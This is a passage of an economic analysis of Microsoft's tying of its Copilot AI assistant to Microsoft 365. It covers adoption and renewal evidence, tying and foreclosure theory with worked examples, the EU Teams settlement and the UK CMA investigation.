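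The number of buying decisions is also far smaller than the number of seats. In July Microsoft named 14 large customers, among them NHS England with 505,000 clinicians and staff and the accounting firm EY with 400,000 employees. Together the 14 account for about 2 million seats, bought or planned. If a few such customers changed their minds, the conversion rate would fall visibly even if nearly everyone else behaved as before.

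### Bought, used, renewed and preferred

There is little good evidence on how many of the seats companies buy sit idle. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it* reports that between 20% and 30% of licensed seats are active in a given week, and attributes the figure to unnamed enterprise surveys. IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* gives the same range but attributes it to a leaked memo by Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot at Microsoft. IDM also presents the conversion rate of under 4.5% as a disclosure from the memo, although it can be calculated from the 20 million and 450 million that Microsoft had already announced. The weekly figure is a rumour, since the two articles attribute it to different sources and neither describes how it was measured.

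It isn't obviously wrong, though. Holmes reports in *Microsoft Offers Training Funds for Copilot AI Customers* that Microsoft executives have warned of light use at large companies that pay for Copilot.

Microsoft's figures look much better, but they count monthly rather than weekly use. Microsoft's *The next measure of AI momentum is work transformed* (2026) defines "high usage" as more than 80% of a customer's users being active in a month. On its July call, Microsoft said customers now reach that level within days of deployment, down from months a year earlier. A company with 1,000 Copilot users would meet the threshold if 810 of them each opened it once a month, yet if those visits were spread evenly over the month, fewer than 200 people would use it in any week. Monthly use above 80% is therefore compatible with weekly use of 20%. Microsoft also doesn't give the share of customers that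 reach the threshold.

On the July call Microsoft described Copilot's average weekly engagement as "on par with Outlook and Teams". If engagement means activity per active user, a small group of enthusiasts could produce that result. UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* (2026) sets the claim beside Sensor Tower's estimate that the Copilot app had about 6 million daily users in February 2026, compared with 82 million for Gemini and 440 million for ChatGPT. This estimate excludes people who use Copilot only inside Word or Outlook, so it probably understates use at work. The comparison with ChatGPT is also unfair because Copilot is sold to companies by the seat.

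Interaction counts are even worse evidence of lock-in. Microsoft announced in January that its compliance software had audited 24 billion Copilot interactions in a quarter. That would be about 25 every working day for each of the 15 million paid seats, which is hard to believe. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft 365 Exceeds 450 Million Commercial Paid Seats* (2026) calls the statistic meaningless as a measure of paid users' activity, because the software records all Copilot interactions, presumably including many by free users.

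Renewals would be the most useful evidence on lock-in, but Microsoft's results give net additions instead, which are new seats minus dropped ones. Between April and July, the total would have risen by 10 million whether customers bought 10 million seats and dropped none or bought 13 million and dropped 3 million.

Few seats can have come up for renewal yet. The 15 million seats in January were 160% more than a year earlier, so customers had fewer than 6 million at the end of 2024. At least half of the 30 million seats in July were less than seven months old. On one-year contracts, none of those newer seats would come up for renewal before January 2027, and many customers have longer contracts. Microsoft's signed but undelivered business, which includes cloud computing, has an average duration of 2.3 years. The rise in seats between January and July therefore came almost entirely from first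 purchases, by customers not yet locked in to Copilot.

Purchases also don't show which assistant staff prefer. Few of the Copilot users in Zou's survey made it their main assistant, but the respondents didn't all have the same assistants available. A better survey would ask workers whose employer provides both Copilot and another assistant, such as ChatGPT, which one they used the last time they drafted a letter or summarised a meeting. The results would still understate workers' preference for Copilot, because companies that were happy with it would be less likely to have bought ChatGPT as well. Comparing departments within one company, some with both assistants and some with only Copilot, would reduce that problem if the company had assigned the assistants for reasons unrelated to need.

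### Free, withdrawn, then rationed

Microsoft changed what staff without a paid licence could do with Copilot several times in about a year. In September 2025 it added Copilot Chat to the Office apps at no extra cost. In spring 2026 it removed Copilot Chat from those apps for unlicensed staff, on terms that depended on the customer's size. It raised the price of the suite in July, and in November it began limiting how much unlicensed staff could use Copilot Chat anywhere.

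The theory of investing and harvesting predicts that a seller expecting its users to become attached will offer a free period and then charge. A seller offering an ordinary free sample would do the same. In both cases more companies buy after the free period than before it. Attached companies would pay even if they could switch to an equally good product, whereas a free sample would only have taught companies what they were buying.

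Paid seats rose by about 5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and about 10 million in the second, when Microsoft withdrew the free assistant from Office. Comparing the totals before and after can't separate the effect of the withdrawal from that of other events in the second quarter. Microsoft launched E7, a suite that combines Copilot with its security and sign-in products, and released Cowork, a Copilot feature that carries out tasks with several steps. June is also the last month of its financial year, when sales staff usually push hardest to close deals. Many customers were also getting 20% to 40% off the list price, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

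The different terms for large and small customers are more promising. When a rule changes only for companies above a certain size, those just above and just below that size are similar enough to compare. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. Suppose the threshold were 2,000 seats, and conversion rose from 4% to 6% among companies just below it and from 4% to 9% among those just above it. The 2-point rise below the threshold would be the effect of everything that reached both groups, such as Cowork and the end of the financial year. The additional 3 points above it would be the effect of the harsher terms, provided Microsoft hadn't also treated the two groups differently in some other way, such as by offering larger discounts above the threshold.

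The calculation needs monthly data on each company's total seats, paid Copilot seats and price paid, starting before September 2025, along with its contract end date and earlier use of Copilot Chat. Microsoft has all of this, but it doesn't have good records of what the same companies spent on rivals. Without those records, a company that paid to keep Copilot looks the same as one that would have bought an assistant anyway, and a company that let its staff move to Claude looks the same as one that gave up on AI. The CMA could get both sets of records by asking Microsoft and its rivals for data on the same UK customers.

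The staggered start of November's limits provides a second, much smaller experiment. *Microsoft Starts Limiting Copilot Chat Usage For Users Without Paid Licenses* (Millward, 2026) reports that the limits began on 2 November for organisations with up to 2,000 seats and on 9 November for larger ones. One week is too short to observe purchases. However, in most organisations, users who reach the limit see a message with an option to ask an administrator for a paid licence, and Microsoft could compare the number of requests from the two groups during that week.

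The limits also vary during the day, and Microsoft doesn't publish them. One of two equally heavy Copilot Chat users may therefore reach the limit while the other doesn't, depending on when they were working. For a researcher with access to the logs, this is close to random assignment. If the person who reached the limit opened ChatGPT instead and was still using it a month later, little was holding her to Copilot. If she waited for the limit to reset, she may have been attached to Copilot, or her employer may have blocked the alternatives.

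### What the price rise shows about the suite

The July price rise tests lock-in to the Microsoft 365 suite rather than to the assistant. According to Digital Trends, the American price rose from $6 to $7 per user per month for Business Basic and from $12.50 to $14 for Business Standard, while several enterprise and frontline plans rose by 5% to 33%. In the quarter after the rise, Microsoft 365 still had 5% more seats than a year earlier, according to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), compared with 6% in the quarter before.

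Microsoft blamed the slowdown on weaker sales execution. Even if the price rise caused all of it, customers gave up about 1% of seats in response to an increase of around 12% on a typical plan, an elasticity of roughly −0.1. Egan and colleagues estimated an elasticity of −4.6 for consumers' AI subscriptions. The comparison understates how sensitive Microsoft's customers are to price, since those in the middle of a contract may not have paid the new price yet and one quarter is very little time to change office software. Still, the gap between the two estimates is so large that better data probably wouldn't close it.

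Lock-in to the suite also helps to explain why the conversion rate may matter less to Microsoft than the press assumes. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros calculates that an average price rise of $2 a month on 450 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. Selling Copilot to 30 million people at the full $30 a month would bring in the same amount, but most of them don't pay full price, and Copilot costs more to run. A company that can't easily leave the suite can therefore fund a good deal of Microsoft's AI through higher subscription prices, even if it buys no AI products.

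### Google's conversion rate is 100%

In January 2025, Google began including Gemini in its Workspace business and enterprise plans instead of selling it as an add-on, and raised prices at the same time. Business Standard, for example, went from $12 to $14 per user per month. Customers on these plans got Gemini whether or not they wanted it, so a conversion rate for Workspace would be 100% and would not show how many customers would have paid for Gemini separately.

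Microsoft is moving in the same direction for some customers. Small businesses can now buy Business Standard with the paid Copilot for $23.50 a month. Copilot adds $9.50 to the price, less than a third of the add-on's $30 list price. For a business to choose a rival at $20 a month instead, the rival would have to be worth $10.50 a month more to it than Copilot. E7 similarly bundles Copilot with security software for large companies, and by October it had millions of paid seats. A company that buys E7 for everybody adds a paid Copilot seat for each employee, whether it wanted the assistant or the security software.

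A more useful comparison would be how many ChatGPT and Claude seats the two suites' customers buy. Workspace customers have had Gemini by default since early 2025, while most Microsoft customers had a limited free version of an assistant that was later cut back. If an included assistant makes companies stop looking elsewhere, Workspace customers should by now be buying fewer of those seats than similar Microsoft customers. Similar customers are hard to find, because companies that chose Workspace tend to be more comfortable working in a browser, which might also make them more willing to open a rival assistant in another tab.

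### Two readings of a low rate

Greg DeMichillie, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, concluded in January that "Office isn't much of an advantage" in selling AI. He pointed out that OpenAI had about 35 million paying users by then, with only its core product to attract them. On this reading, Office's hold on customers doesn't extend to the AI add-on. The discounts support this reading. So does the training money that, according to Holmes, Microsoft offered some large customers who bought many licences, since a seller wouldn't need to offer it to customers who had no real alternative.

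The comparison with OpenAI is weaker than it looks because most of OpenAI's paying users were consumers, who can subscribe in a minute, while a company needs a budget and a security review. Copilot also had 30 million seats by July.

DeMichillie's colleague Jim Gaynor noted that Microsoft has often relied on suites and bundles until it wins. On this second reading, January was too early to judge, because staff get used to an included assistant gradually and purchasing departments act only when contracts end. The conversion rate doubled in six months, which is consistent with this reading but equally consistent with the product getting better. Microsoft says user satisfaction doubled over three quarters, and that NHS England decided on its rollout after a trial in which Copilot saved staff an average of 43 minutes a day. Time savings that large could explain demand for Copilot without lock-in.

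Inertia also works differently before and after a purchase. Before a company buys Copilot, habit and inattention keep the conversion rate down. Afterwards, they may keep the company paying, if the contract renews automatically or the purchasing department repeats the order. A low rate of first purchases is therefore evidence that being tied to the suite was not enough to make most companies buy Copilot at the price and quality they were offered, but not that customers who do buy will find it easy to stop.

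Renewals and rival purchases would separate the two readings, as follows.

| What to look at | If the suite's hold stops at the add-on | If free inclusion works slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals where few staff use Copilot | Companies cut the idle seats | Companies renew them anyway |
| Renewals when a discount ends | Seats fall sharply, and some of the money goes to rivals | Seats hardly fall |
| Purchases of rival assistants | As common among Microsoft's customers as among similar companies elsewhere | Less common each year, especially where staff had the free version longest |
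| A rival that becomes clearly better | Companies move when the contract ends | Companies stay, or pay for both |

The first row is probably the best test, because it can help show whether customers keep a product because it is useful or for some other reason. Suppose two companies each have 300 Copilot seats, with 250 weekly users at one and 75 at the other. If both renew all 300, usefulness can explain the first renewal but hardly the second. Across thousands of companies, a strong relationship between use and renewal would suggest that customers were judging the product at each renewal, while a weak one would suggest that something else was keeping them. Contract dates and discounts would help to show what.

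E7 makes all of this harder to observe. A company that wants to drop Copilot from the package may lose the package price on its security and sign-in software too, so its renewal no longer shows whether it wants the assistant. Any analysis of renewals would have to separate E7 seats from seats bought as an add-on, and Microsoft's announced total of 30 million does not.

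## How can tying make rival products worse?

A company that uses an office suite with a built-in AI assistant will pay for another assistant only if it expects enough extra value. Tying can therefore take customers away from rivals, but why the suite's seller would gain is less obvious. From the 1950s on, economists linked to the University of Chicago argued that sellers usually don't gain from tying. Much of the later theory is about situations in which their argument fails.

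### The Chicago argument

Whinston (1989), in *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion*, quotes an example from the legal scholar Richard Posner. A customer will pay up to $1 for a calculation that needs one second of computer time and ten punch cards, which anyone can buy for 1 cent each. The only maker of the computer can rent it out for 90 cents a second, or it can force customers to buy its own cards at 10 cents each, in which case they will pay nothing for the computer. The customer spends $1 either way, and the maker gains nothing from the tie.

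The same reasoning applies to products that people can use separately. Suppose every customer values an office suite at £30 per seat per month, and supplying it costs almost nothing. The suite owner's assistant is worth £40 and a rival's is worth £50. Each assistant costs £8 a month to run, and competition keeps the rival's price at £8.

If the owner sells the suite alone, it earns £30 a seat. If it sells the suite only together with its own assistant, customers value the package at £70, but they would be £42 better off refusing it and buying just the better assistant, so the owner can't charge more than £28. After running costs, it earns £20. The tie costs it £10 a seat, the amount by which its assistant is worse.

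This assumes that rivals sell at cost, so losing customers can't drive them out, and that everyone values the suite equally, so the owner already collects its full value. It also assumes that what customers buy today doesn't affect what they buy later, and that nobody threatens the suite itself.

### A rival with fixed costs

Whinston dropped the first assumption. Suppose only one rival makes the better assistant, and it has to cover a fixed development cost. Without a tie, it can charge £18 a seat, because the owner can't profitably sell the worse assistant for less than £8. The rival earns £10 a seat towards its development cost.

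Now the owner commits to selling only the package. It earns nothing from the suite unless the customer also takes its assistant, so it would rather cut the package price almost to £8 than lose the sale. At £8 the package leaves a customer £62 better off, while the rival can offer a gain of at most £42. The rival earns nothing and closes. The owner can then charge £70 for the package and earn £62 a seat, compared with £30 before.

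If the rival survives, the tie just loses money, so in this version the owner must be unable to back out of it. Whinston's examples of such commitments include building components together and making interfaces incompatible. A discount the owner could withdraw next month would not be enough.

Whinston also found an exception when the assistant is useless without the suite. The owner then benefits from a better rival assistant, because it can charge more for the suite. The owner again has a motive to exclude rivals if customers have an inferior alternative suite or another use for the assistant. Office AI falls between these cases. People can use Claude in a browser without Microsoft 365, but a tool that answers questions about a firm's Outlook mail needs access to that mail.

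### Upgrades and switching costs

In *Tying, Upgrades, and Switching Costs in Durable-Goods Markets* (2005, final version 2012), Carlton and Waldman found that the owner of an essential suite may still tie an add-on product to it if customers will buy again later. Their model has two periods and a rival with a better add-on, which for office software could be a word processor or an assistant.

In the first case, customers buy software outright. If they choose the rival's add-on in the first period, they already own the suite in the second, so the rival can sell them the upgrade and keep all the profit from it. The suite's seller can prevent this by tying in the first period. When the upgrade is valuable enough, the seller ties even though customers get a worse product in both periods.

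Subscriptions remove this motive because the owner can collect the value of the upgrade by raising the suite's price in the second period. But Carlton and Waldman found that switching costs can bring the motive back. Suppose customers used the rival's assistant in the first period. In the second, it is worth £16 more to them than the owner's, and £10 of that comes from its quality and £6 from the switching cost. The model assumes that the two companies split this £16 equally, so the owner gets £8 through a higher suite price. If a tie had made customers start with the owner's assistant, the owner would get all of the £6 and none of the £10.

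With these numbers, the tie isn't profitable. If the switching cost were £14, the owner would get £14 with the tie and £12 without it. In general, the tie raises second-period profit only if the switching cost exceeds the rival's quality advantage, and that gain must also make up for any first-period profit the owner gives up. Tying therefore remains a danger when models are similar in quality, because as the quality gap shrinks, a smaller switching cost is enough to make tying worthwhile.

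The tie usually wastes value, but not always, because it can save the cost of two companies developing the same upgrade. In the example, the loss on a million seats would be £120 million a year, so saving one £40 million development project would not justify the tie.

The model fits an office assistant better the more the assistant needs the suite. *Tying with Network Effects* (Choi, Jeon and Whinston, 2025) rejects the model for Microsoft's Teams because people can use Teams without Office, so Microsoft can't collect a share of a rival's advantage through the price of Office. The model fits better for an assistant that works mainly with a company's own mail and files.

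An owner may also tie to protect the suite. Carlton and Waldman (2002) model a rival that starts with a better add-on and could later enter the main market. Tying denies the rival the early sales that would have made later entry worthwhile. They use this to explain why Microsoft built a browser into Windows. An assistant that writes, stores and circulates documents could similarly grow into an office suite. But Fumagalli and Motta (2019), in *Tying in Evolving Industries, When Future Entry Cannot be Deterred*, show that an owner may give up current profit to exclude a better complementary product even when doing so can't protect its main market.

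### When other users matter

Choi and colleagues dropped the assumption that all customers value the suite equally, and added network effects. Their result doesn't require the seller to commit to tying or the rival to shut down.

Suppose a large firm values the suite at £55 a seat and a small firm with the same number of seats values it at £30. The suite's owner earns most by charging both £30 a seat, which leaves the large firm a gain of £25 a seat. Suppose also that an assistant is worth £12 more to each firm if the other uses it too, perhaps because they share files and automated workflows. Without a tie, both firms choose the rival's better assistant.

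If the owner now sells only the package, at £39, the large firm gets £56 of net value from it. The rival's assistant alone, priced at its cost of £8, would give the large firm £54 even if the small firm used it too, so the large firm takes the package. The small firm then gets £43 of net value from the package, including £12 from sharing with the large firm, compared with £42 from the rival's assistant, so it now chooses the package too. The owner earns £31 a seat instead of £30.

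The rival's software has not changed, but it is now worth £12 less to the small firm because the large firm has stopped using it. This is how Choi and colleagues explain the harm from tying Teams. AI assistants probably have weaker network effects than a chat program, since most people can use an assistant well alone, although shared agents may change this.

### Free inclusion and switching costs together

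Most of these models assume that a customer who takes the package can't also use the rival's product, but companies can usually add another AI assistant to their suite. Carlton and Waldman point out that if customers can undo a tie at no cost, the tie has the same effect as pricing the tied product at zero. The question is then whether the rival can compete with a free product.

Suppose a company already uses the owner's assistant, and switching would cost £216 a seat, or £6 a month over a three-year contract. If the owner charges £20 for its assistant, which is worth £40 to the customer, staying gives the customer £20 of net value. The rival's assistant is worth £50, less £6 for the switch, so the rival can charge up to £24. If the owner includes its assistant free, staying gives the customer £40, and the rival can charge only £4, half of what its assistant costs to run.

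| What the owner does | Rival's highest price with a switching cost of £6 | Rival's highest price with no switching cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sells its assistant for £20 | £24 | £30 |
| Includes it free | £4 | £10 |
| Sells it for £20 and withholds work context | £19 | £25 |
| Includes it free and withholds work context | Nothing: it would have to pay the customer £1 | £5 |

The free price and the switching cost together exclude the rival, although its assistant is better, but neither would do so alone. If the competing product is priced at £20, the rival can easily cover its cost despite the switching cost. If the competing product is free but switching costs nothing, the rival can still survive because it can charge £10, which covers its £8 cost.

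Customers gain at first because an assistant that used to cost £20 is now free, but they lose later if the owner raises the suite's price or has less reason to improve the assistant. The rival can still win new customers who have never used either assistant, since they have no switching cost, but nearly all large organisations have an office suite.

Including an assistant for free also costs the owner more than including a browser did. As Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta (2026) point out in *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition*, another copy of a browser costs almost nothing, while every use of an assistant takes computing power. At £8 a seat per month, a million free seats cost £96 million a year. The owner can limit free use to save money, which leaves more room for rivals. But a company with profits elsewhere can bear the expense for longer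 than one that sells only AI.

An owner that wants to exclude a much better rival may need to set a price below zero, which is rarely practical. *A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Nonnegative Price Constraints* argues that tying can overcome this limit, so the Chicago argument fails where products are already free. According to Carlton and Waldman, making a rival's product costlier to add to the package has the same effect as a negative price.

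### Withholding work context

The table's last two rows show this. Suppose £5 of the rival assistant's £50 value comes from reading a company's mail, files and calendars. If the owner blocks that access, the assistant is worth only £45 the next day, even though its model hasn't changed. Even without a switching cost, the rival can then charge only £5 against a free product, which doesn't cover its running cost. Carlton and Waldman gave Microsoft's secret programming interfaces as an example of the same tactic.

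The owner can also sell access on terms that achieve the same result. The anonymous provider of AI services that wrote to the CMA alleges that outside assistants can use Work IQ, which supplies Copilot with a company's work context, only if the customer has a Copilot licence. In the example, if a customer must buy the owner's assistant for £20 to give the rival full access, the rival can charge only £4 on top, the same as if the owner's assistant were free. The rival would do better without the context, because it could charge up to £19 even though its product would be worth only £45.

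An owner that sells access gives up income by withholding it. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models this trade-off for a company that sells an AI model to application developers and also competes with them. The quality of an application is:

quality = α × quality of the supplied input + (1 − α) × the developer's own work

Suppose a company sells its own assistant and also supplies an input that a rival's assistant uses. It earns £12 on each seat of its own assistant and charges the rival £3 a seat for access. If it worsens that access and the rival loses 100 seats, half of which move to the company's own assistant, it gains £600 and loses £300 in access fees. If all 100 seats go to a third company, it only loses the £300. Besanson finds that degrading the input is more profitable when the owner's own margin is high, when it earns little from access, and when rivals can't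 easily get the input elsewhere.

AI models and work context differ on the last condition. A developer can use a routing service to replace a degraded model within days, but the mail that a company keeps in Outlook is available only through Microsoft. Besanson also expects routing to weaken the motive for degradation. Besanson's economic model includes only one supplier, and its comparison of real companies relies partly on judgement, so it is more useful for identifying when degradation is a risk than for establishing that a particular company is responsible for it.

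A worse input also makes the rival invest less, because each improvement to its own product wins fewer customers and so earns less. The strategy of degrading a rival's input predates generative AI. *Leveraging Monopoly Power by Degrading Interoperability* (Genakos, Kühn and Van Reenen, 2011) presents theory and evidence on it from computer markets.

### Too few customers to pay for improvement

A rival can also fall behind over several years even if its access stays the same. Suppose it could spend £40 million to develop an upgrade worth £5 per seat per month, and raise its price by that amount. If it can sell to a million seats, the upgrade brings in £60 million a year. If free inclusion leaves it only 300,000 seats, the upgrade brings in £18 million a year, and the rival drops it. It would need about 670,000 seats to recover the cost in a year.

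Tying gives the owner more incentive to invest. With the other 700,000 seats, the same upgrade would be worth £42 million a year to the owner, so it might go ahead. Choi (2004) describes this effect in *Antitrust Analysis of Tying Arrangements*. A tie lets the owner spread its research costs over more units and leaves rivals fewer units to spread theirs over, so tying can be profitable even if no rival closes. If the value of the owner's assistant rises from £40 to £45 and the rival's stays at £50, the quality gap halves. Somebody who compares the products two years later may attribute the owner's success to quality.

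The result depends on how long an upgrade keeps its value. Over three years, 300,000 seats would earn £54 million, which is enough to justify the upgrade. A lead in AI models often lasts only months, so it's reasonable to require a quick return. But the maker of an assistant can also use a better model in its API business and consumer product. Losing office customers therefore threatens features made for them, such as a tool that edits Excel workbooks, much more than it threatens the model itself.

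Tying can also make a rival's return depend on another company's success. Choi and Stefanadis (2001), in *Tying, Investment, and the Dynamic Leverage Theory*, studied an owner that could face new competitors for both of its products. A new assistant that customers can't combine with the old suite will sell only if another new product replaces the suite. If the chance of that is one in two, the expected return on the upgrade falls from £60 million to £30 million, and the rival again drops it.

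Phone and browser defaults can also limit a rival's reach. *Upstream Bundling and Leverage of Market Power* (de Cornière and Taylor, 2021) models suppliers competing for the best places on a device, such as the default application. If a phone maker would lose an app store its customers expect by making a rival assistant the default, the rival has to offer much more for that position. Choi and colleagues note that this lowers what rivals are willing to bid, so the app store's owner faces weaker competition.

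### The case for integration

An owner may combine its products for reasons that have nothing to do with rivals. An assistant inside a word processor can edit the page the user is looking at. It can also follow permissions the user's company has already set, so a trainee doesn't get answers drawn from the salary file. Each outside tool with access to email is another place where data could leak. ICLE, an American law and economics centre, accepts that integration may improve quality and lower the costs of buying and using software, while noting regulators' fears about market power.

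Having one contract saves customers money, but fairly little. In the migration bill for 1,000 people, connecting and approving a new assistant cost £42,000, or a little over £1 per seat per month over three years. Making the assistant work better could matter much more. If integration raised the value to customers of the owner's assistant from £40 to £52 and left the rival's at £50, customers would be right to choose the owner's even without a discount.

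A single seller of both products may also charge less than two separate sellers would. Suppose customers' values for a suite and assistant together are spread evenly from zero to £100, and supplying them costs nothing. Two separate sellers would each charge about £33, or £67 in total, because neither takes into account that raising its price reduces the other's sales. One seller of both would charge £50, sell to half the customers instead of a third, and earn more than the two sellers combined. Economists call the extra mark-up a double margin. Chan and colleagues, who work for the consulting firm Bates White, apply the point to computing. Google runs Gemini on its own chips and cloud, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic buy computing from outside suppliers that also seek a profit.

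A seller may bundle products without wanting to exclude anybody. *Bundling Complements* (2026) studies a seller with no competitors whose products are worth more together, and finds that it often does best by selling them only as a package. AI companies do something similar when they offer their most advanced models only as part of a subscription.

Bundling raises quality for users when the improvement depends on the products working closely together and the owner couldn't safely or cheaply give outsiders the same access. If it could, customers would be better off with a choice between the integrated assistant and an equally well-connected rival. Carlton and Waldman add that an owner whose assistant is worse has a reason to make a deal with the better company. In the example, the two companies would have £10 a seat to share. Microsoft's use of Anthropic's models within Copilot suggests that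 such deals are possible, though they help the model's maker more than a company trying to sell its own assistant.

### When multi-homing protects the rival

A company can keep the free assistant and also pay for the rival's. If a programmer values the free one at £40 and both together at £60, the rival can charge up to £20, minus the cost of adding its assistant. Because she doesn't have to give up the free assistant, she keeps her stored history and avoids much of the switching cost.

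This protects the rival only if enough users want its product for something the free assistant does badly, the product has access to the same work context, and its customers pay enough to fund its development. The 300,000 seats from the earlier example would be too few to fund an upgrade worth £5 a month to each user. But if those seats belonged to heavy users who valued the upgrade at £12 a month, it would earn £43 million a year and the rival would build it. Claude's high revenue per user suggests that some AI companies can support themselves with such customers.

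In the network-effects model, the owner's advantage from tying vanishes when everybody can multi-home at no cost, but tying may be more profitable when only some can than when nobody can. With the £12 network benefit and £10 quality gap, the formulas of Choi and colleagues give the owner an extra £2 a seat if nobody multi-homes and almost £5 if 60% do. The rival stops cutting its price to win everyone and sells only to customers who use both. Choi and colleagues think large companies with IT departments can multi-home easily, so the theory applies mainly to individuals and small businesses.

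### Evidence that would separate the cases

*How Economics Can Improve Antitrust Doctrine towards Tie-In Sales* recommends dismissing tying cases where the main product faces competition or where the seller ties only to charge different customers different prices, and being very cautious with the rest.

A test can also be too strict. *Google's Hidden Empire* (2025) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission dismissed a bundling concern when Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick. The FTC relied on a test with five conditions, all of which had to hold. Two of them were that the seller could not easily unbundle the products and that the products were not strongly complementary. Choi and colleagues have since shown that tying can exclude rivals even when the seller can easily unbundle the products, and in Carlton and Waldman's model it can do so even when the products are strongly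 complementary. An AI assistant included in a software suite by contract could fail both conditions and still harm competition.

Market shares can't show whether tying made a rival's assistant worse, because the owner also gains share when its own assistant improves. The following evidence would be more useful.

| What to examine | If integration helps users | If tying weakens rivals |
|---|---|---|
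| Blind tests on the same office tasks, before and after a change in access | The owner's results improve and the rival's stay the same | The rival's results get worse |
| The connections that each assistant uses | The owner offers outsiders what its own assistant uses, or has a security reason that it applies to itself | The owner keeps a better connection for itself |
| The owner's forecasts when it included the assistant | The plan makes money even if every rival stays | The plan makes money only if rivals lose customers or leave |
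| Customers with low and high switching costs | Both groups choose the owner's assistant about equally often | Newer customers choose the rival much more often |
| Rivals' cancelled projects | Rivals drop them because customers don't want them | Rivals drop features for the suite's customers but keep building similar ones for others |

The owner's forecasts may be the most revealing evidence, since they show what it expected before anyone knew the outcome, but they can be hard to interpret. An owner might include an assistant that costs it £8 a seat because it expects to raise the suite's price by £10. Customers might accept that increase because they like the assistant or because they can't leave the suite. To tell which, an authority would have to compare them with customers who could leave.

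## What have competition authorities found about tying and rival quality?

Competition authorities can demand evidence that outsiders don't see, such as a seller's forecasts and its rivals' abandoned projects. The European Commission had that power when it investigated Microsoft for tying Teams to its office suite. Its provisional view was that the tie had made rivals invest less. It never ruled on whether Microsoft had broken the law, because the case ended on 12 September 2025 with promises from the company.

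### The Teams case

Slack, a workplace chat service, complained to the Commission in 2020 that selling Teams inside the suite gave Teams an unfair advantage, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft avoids EU fine by agreeing to unbundle Teams from Microsoft 365* (2025). The Commission opened its investigation in 2023 and sent Microsoft formal objections in June 2024. According to Hausfeld's *No more Teams huddle?*, the Commission was concerned that Microsoft had abused a dominant position since at least April 2019 by tying Teams to the online versions of Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook.

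The anonymous provider of AI services that wrote to the CMA quotes recitals 144 to 147 of the decision, which explain how the tie hurt rivals. Most customers eventually settle on one communication tool, even if they keep another for some of their needs. Because Teams was already installed and looked free, they tended to choose it rather than pay for another subscription. Some companies also used a rival's product, but those sales didn't make up for Teams' advantage. Rivals therefore limited their investment and gave up parts of the market, which left Teams "shielded from competition". The Commission also thought that the tie protected Word, Excel and the rest of the suite. It called this a "defensive leveraging strategy" and wrote that Microsoft itself had recognised that the strategy worked.

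This closely matches two theories of tying, one in which a rival has too few customers to pay for improvements and one in which the owner ties to protect its main product. It also weakens the argument that multi-homing keeps rivals competitive. A company that buys Slack for its engineers and uses Teams everywhere else is multi-homing, but it pays Slack only for the engineers.

The passages carry less weight than a finding against Microsoft would, because the Commission used a procedure that makes a company's promises binding without establishing that it did anything wrong. Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter* calls the concerns preliminary. The AI provider, which competes with Copilot, overstates their certainty by writing that the Commission "concluded" these things.

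The Commission also infers harm to rivals' products from what the rivals spent. But rivals would also have cut their spending if customers had simply preferred Teams. Microsoft's own recognition that the strategy worked is harder to dismiss. In its June reply to the CMA, Microsoft (2026) points out that Slack grew to tens of millions of daily users while competing with Teams. That is true, but Slack could still have grown or improved more without the tie.

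### What Microsoft promised, and whether it worked

Microsoft agreed to sell its suites without Teams at a reduced price and to let customers with long-term licences switch to them, according to MLex's *Microsoft's commitments related to Teams accepted by European Commission* (2025). It also agreed to let competing communication tools work with some of its other products, and to let customers take their data out of Teams. The price commitments last seven years, and the interoperability and data commitments last ten, according to EUbusiness. A trustee monitors the commitments, and rivals can take disputes the trustee can't settle to fast-track arbitration.

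The price gap matters most for rivals, because each euro off the suite without Teams reduces by a euro the extra value Slack must offer over Teams to win a customer. Microsoft had already tried a small gap in 2023, when it first sold suites without Teams and took €2 a month off its main enterprise suites in Europe (Microsoft, 2025). It sold Teams separately for €5, so customers who gave up Teams saved less than half its standalone price. The Commission judged these changes insufficient, according to Law Society of Ireland's *Microsoft’s Teams pledges satisfy EU commission* (2025), and nearly two years after they began it still described Teams' position as entrenched. This is probably the best evidence of what a small price gap achieves once most customers have settled on a product.

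The final version requires a minimum price gap between suites with and without Teams, which Microsoft widened by half for some suites after the Commission asked the market for comments. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Teams Settlement Offer Ends EU Abuse Probe* (2025) reports that rivals and customers raised no serious objections. The German video-conferencing company alfaview, one of the complainants, welcomed the result in *EU Commission decision brings fairer market conditions for all providers* (2025). This approval shows that rivals valued the promises, but judging whether they work would require knowing what share of European customers now buy the suite without Teams. It would also require knowing what those customers use instead, since those who drop Teams without buying a replacement would save money but would not help rivals such as Slack.

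Two other features of the settlement limit its value for AI. Five years passed between Slack's complaint and the remedy, far longer than any lead in AI models has lasted. The price commitments also cover only Teams, and the promise to sell Word without Teams until 2032 does not affect whether Microsoft may sell Word with Copilot. In March 2026, six months after the decision, Microsoft announced the E7 suite, which includes Copilot (Kahn, 2026).

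### The British investigation

Under the UK's new digital markets law, the CMA can intervene without first proving an abuse. It may designate a company as having strategic market status if the company has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity and a position of strategic significance. It can then set conduct requirements written for that company, or order other changes to open up a market. It can fine the company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking them.

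The CMA opened the Microsoft investigation on 14 May 2026 and must decide by 13 February 2027. On 16 October it proposed a designation covering productivity suites, PC operating systems, server operating systems, databases and security software. The consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. Microsoft would be the third company designated, after Google and Apple. Salvador notes that the proposal does not change any customer's contract, and that any later rule would need its own legal basis and process.

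The CMA designated Google in search in October 2025 and imposed its first three requirements about eight months later, in June 2026. According to the CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*, it was still consulting in September on a fourth, about user choice. If the CMA moved equally fast with Microsoft, the first rules would arrive around October 2027. By then, every one-year Copilot contract signed by July 2026 would have come up for renewal at least once.

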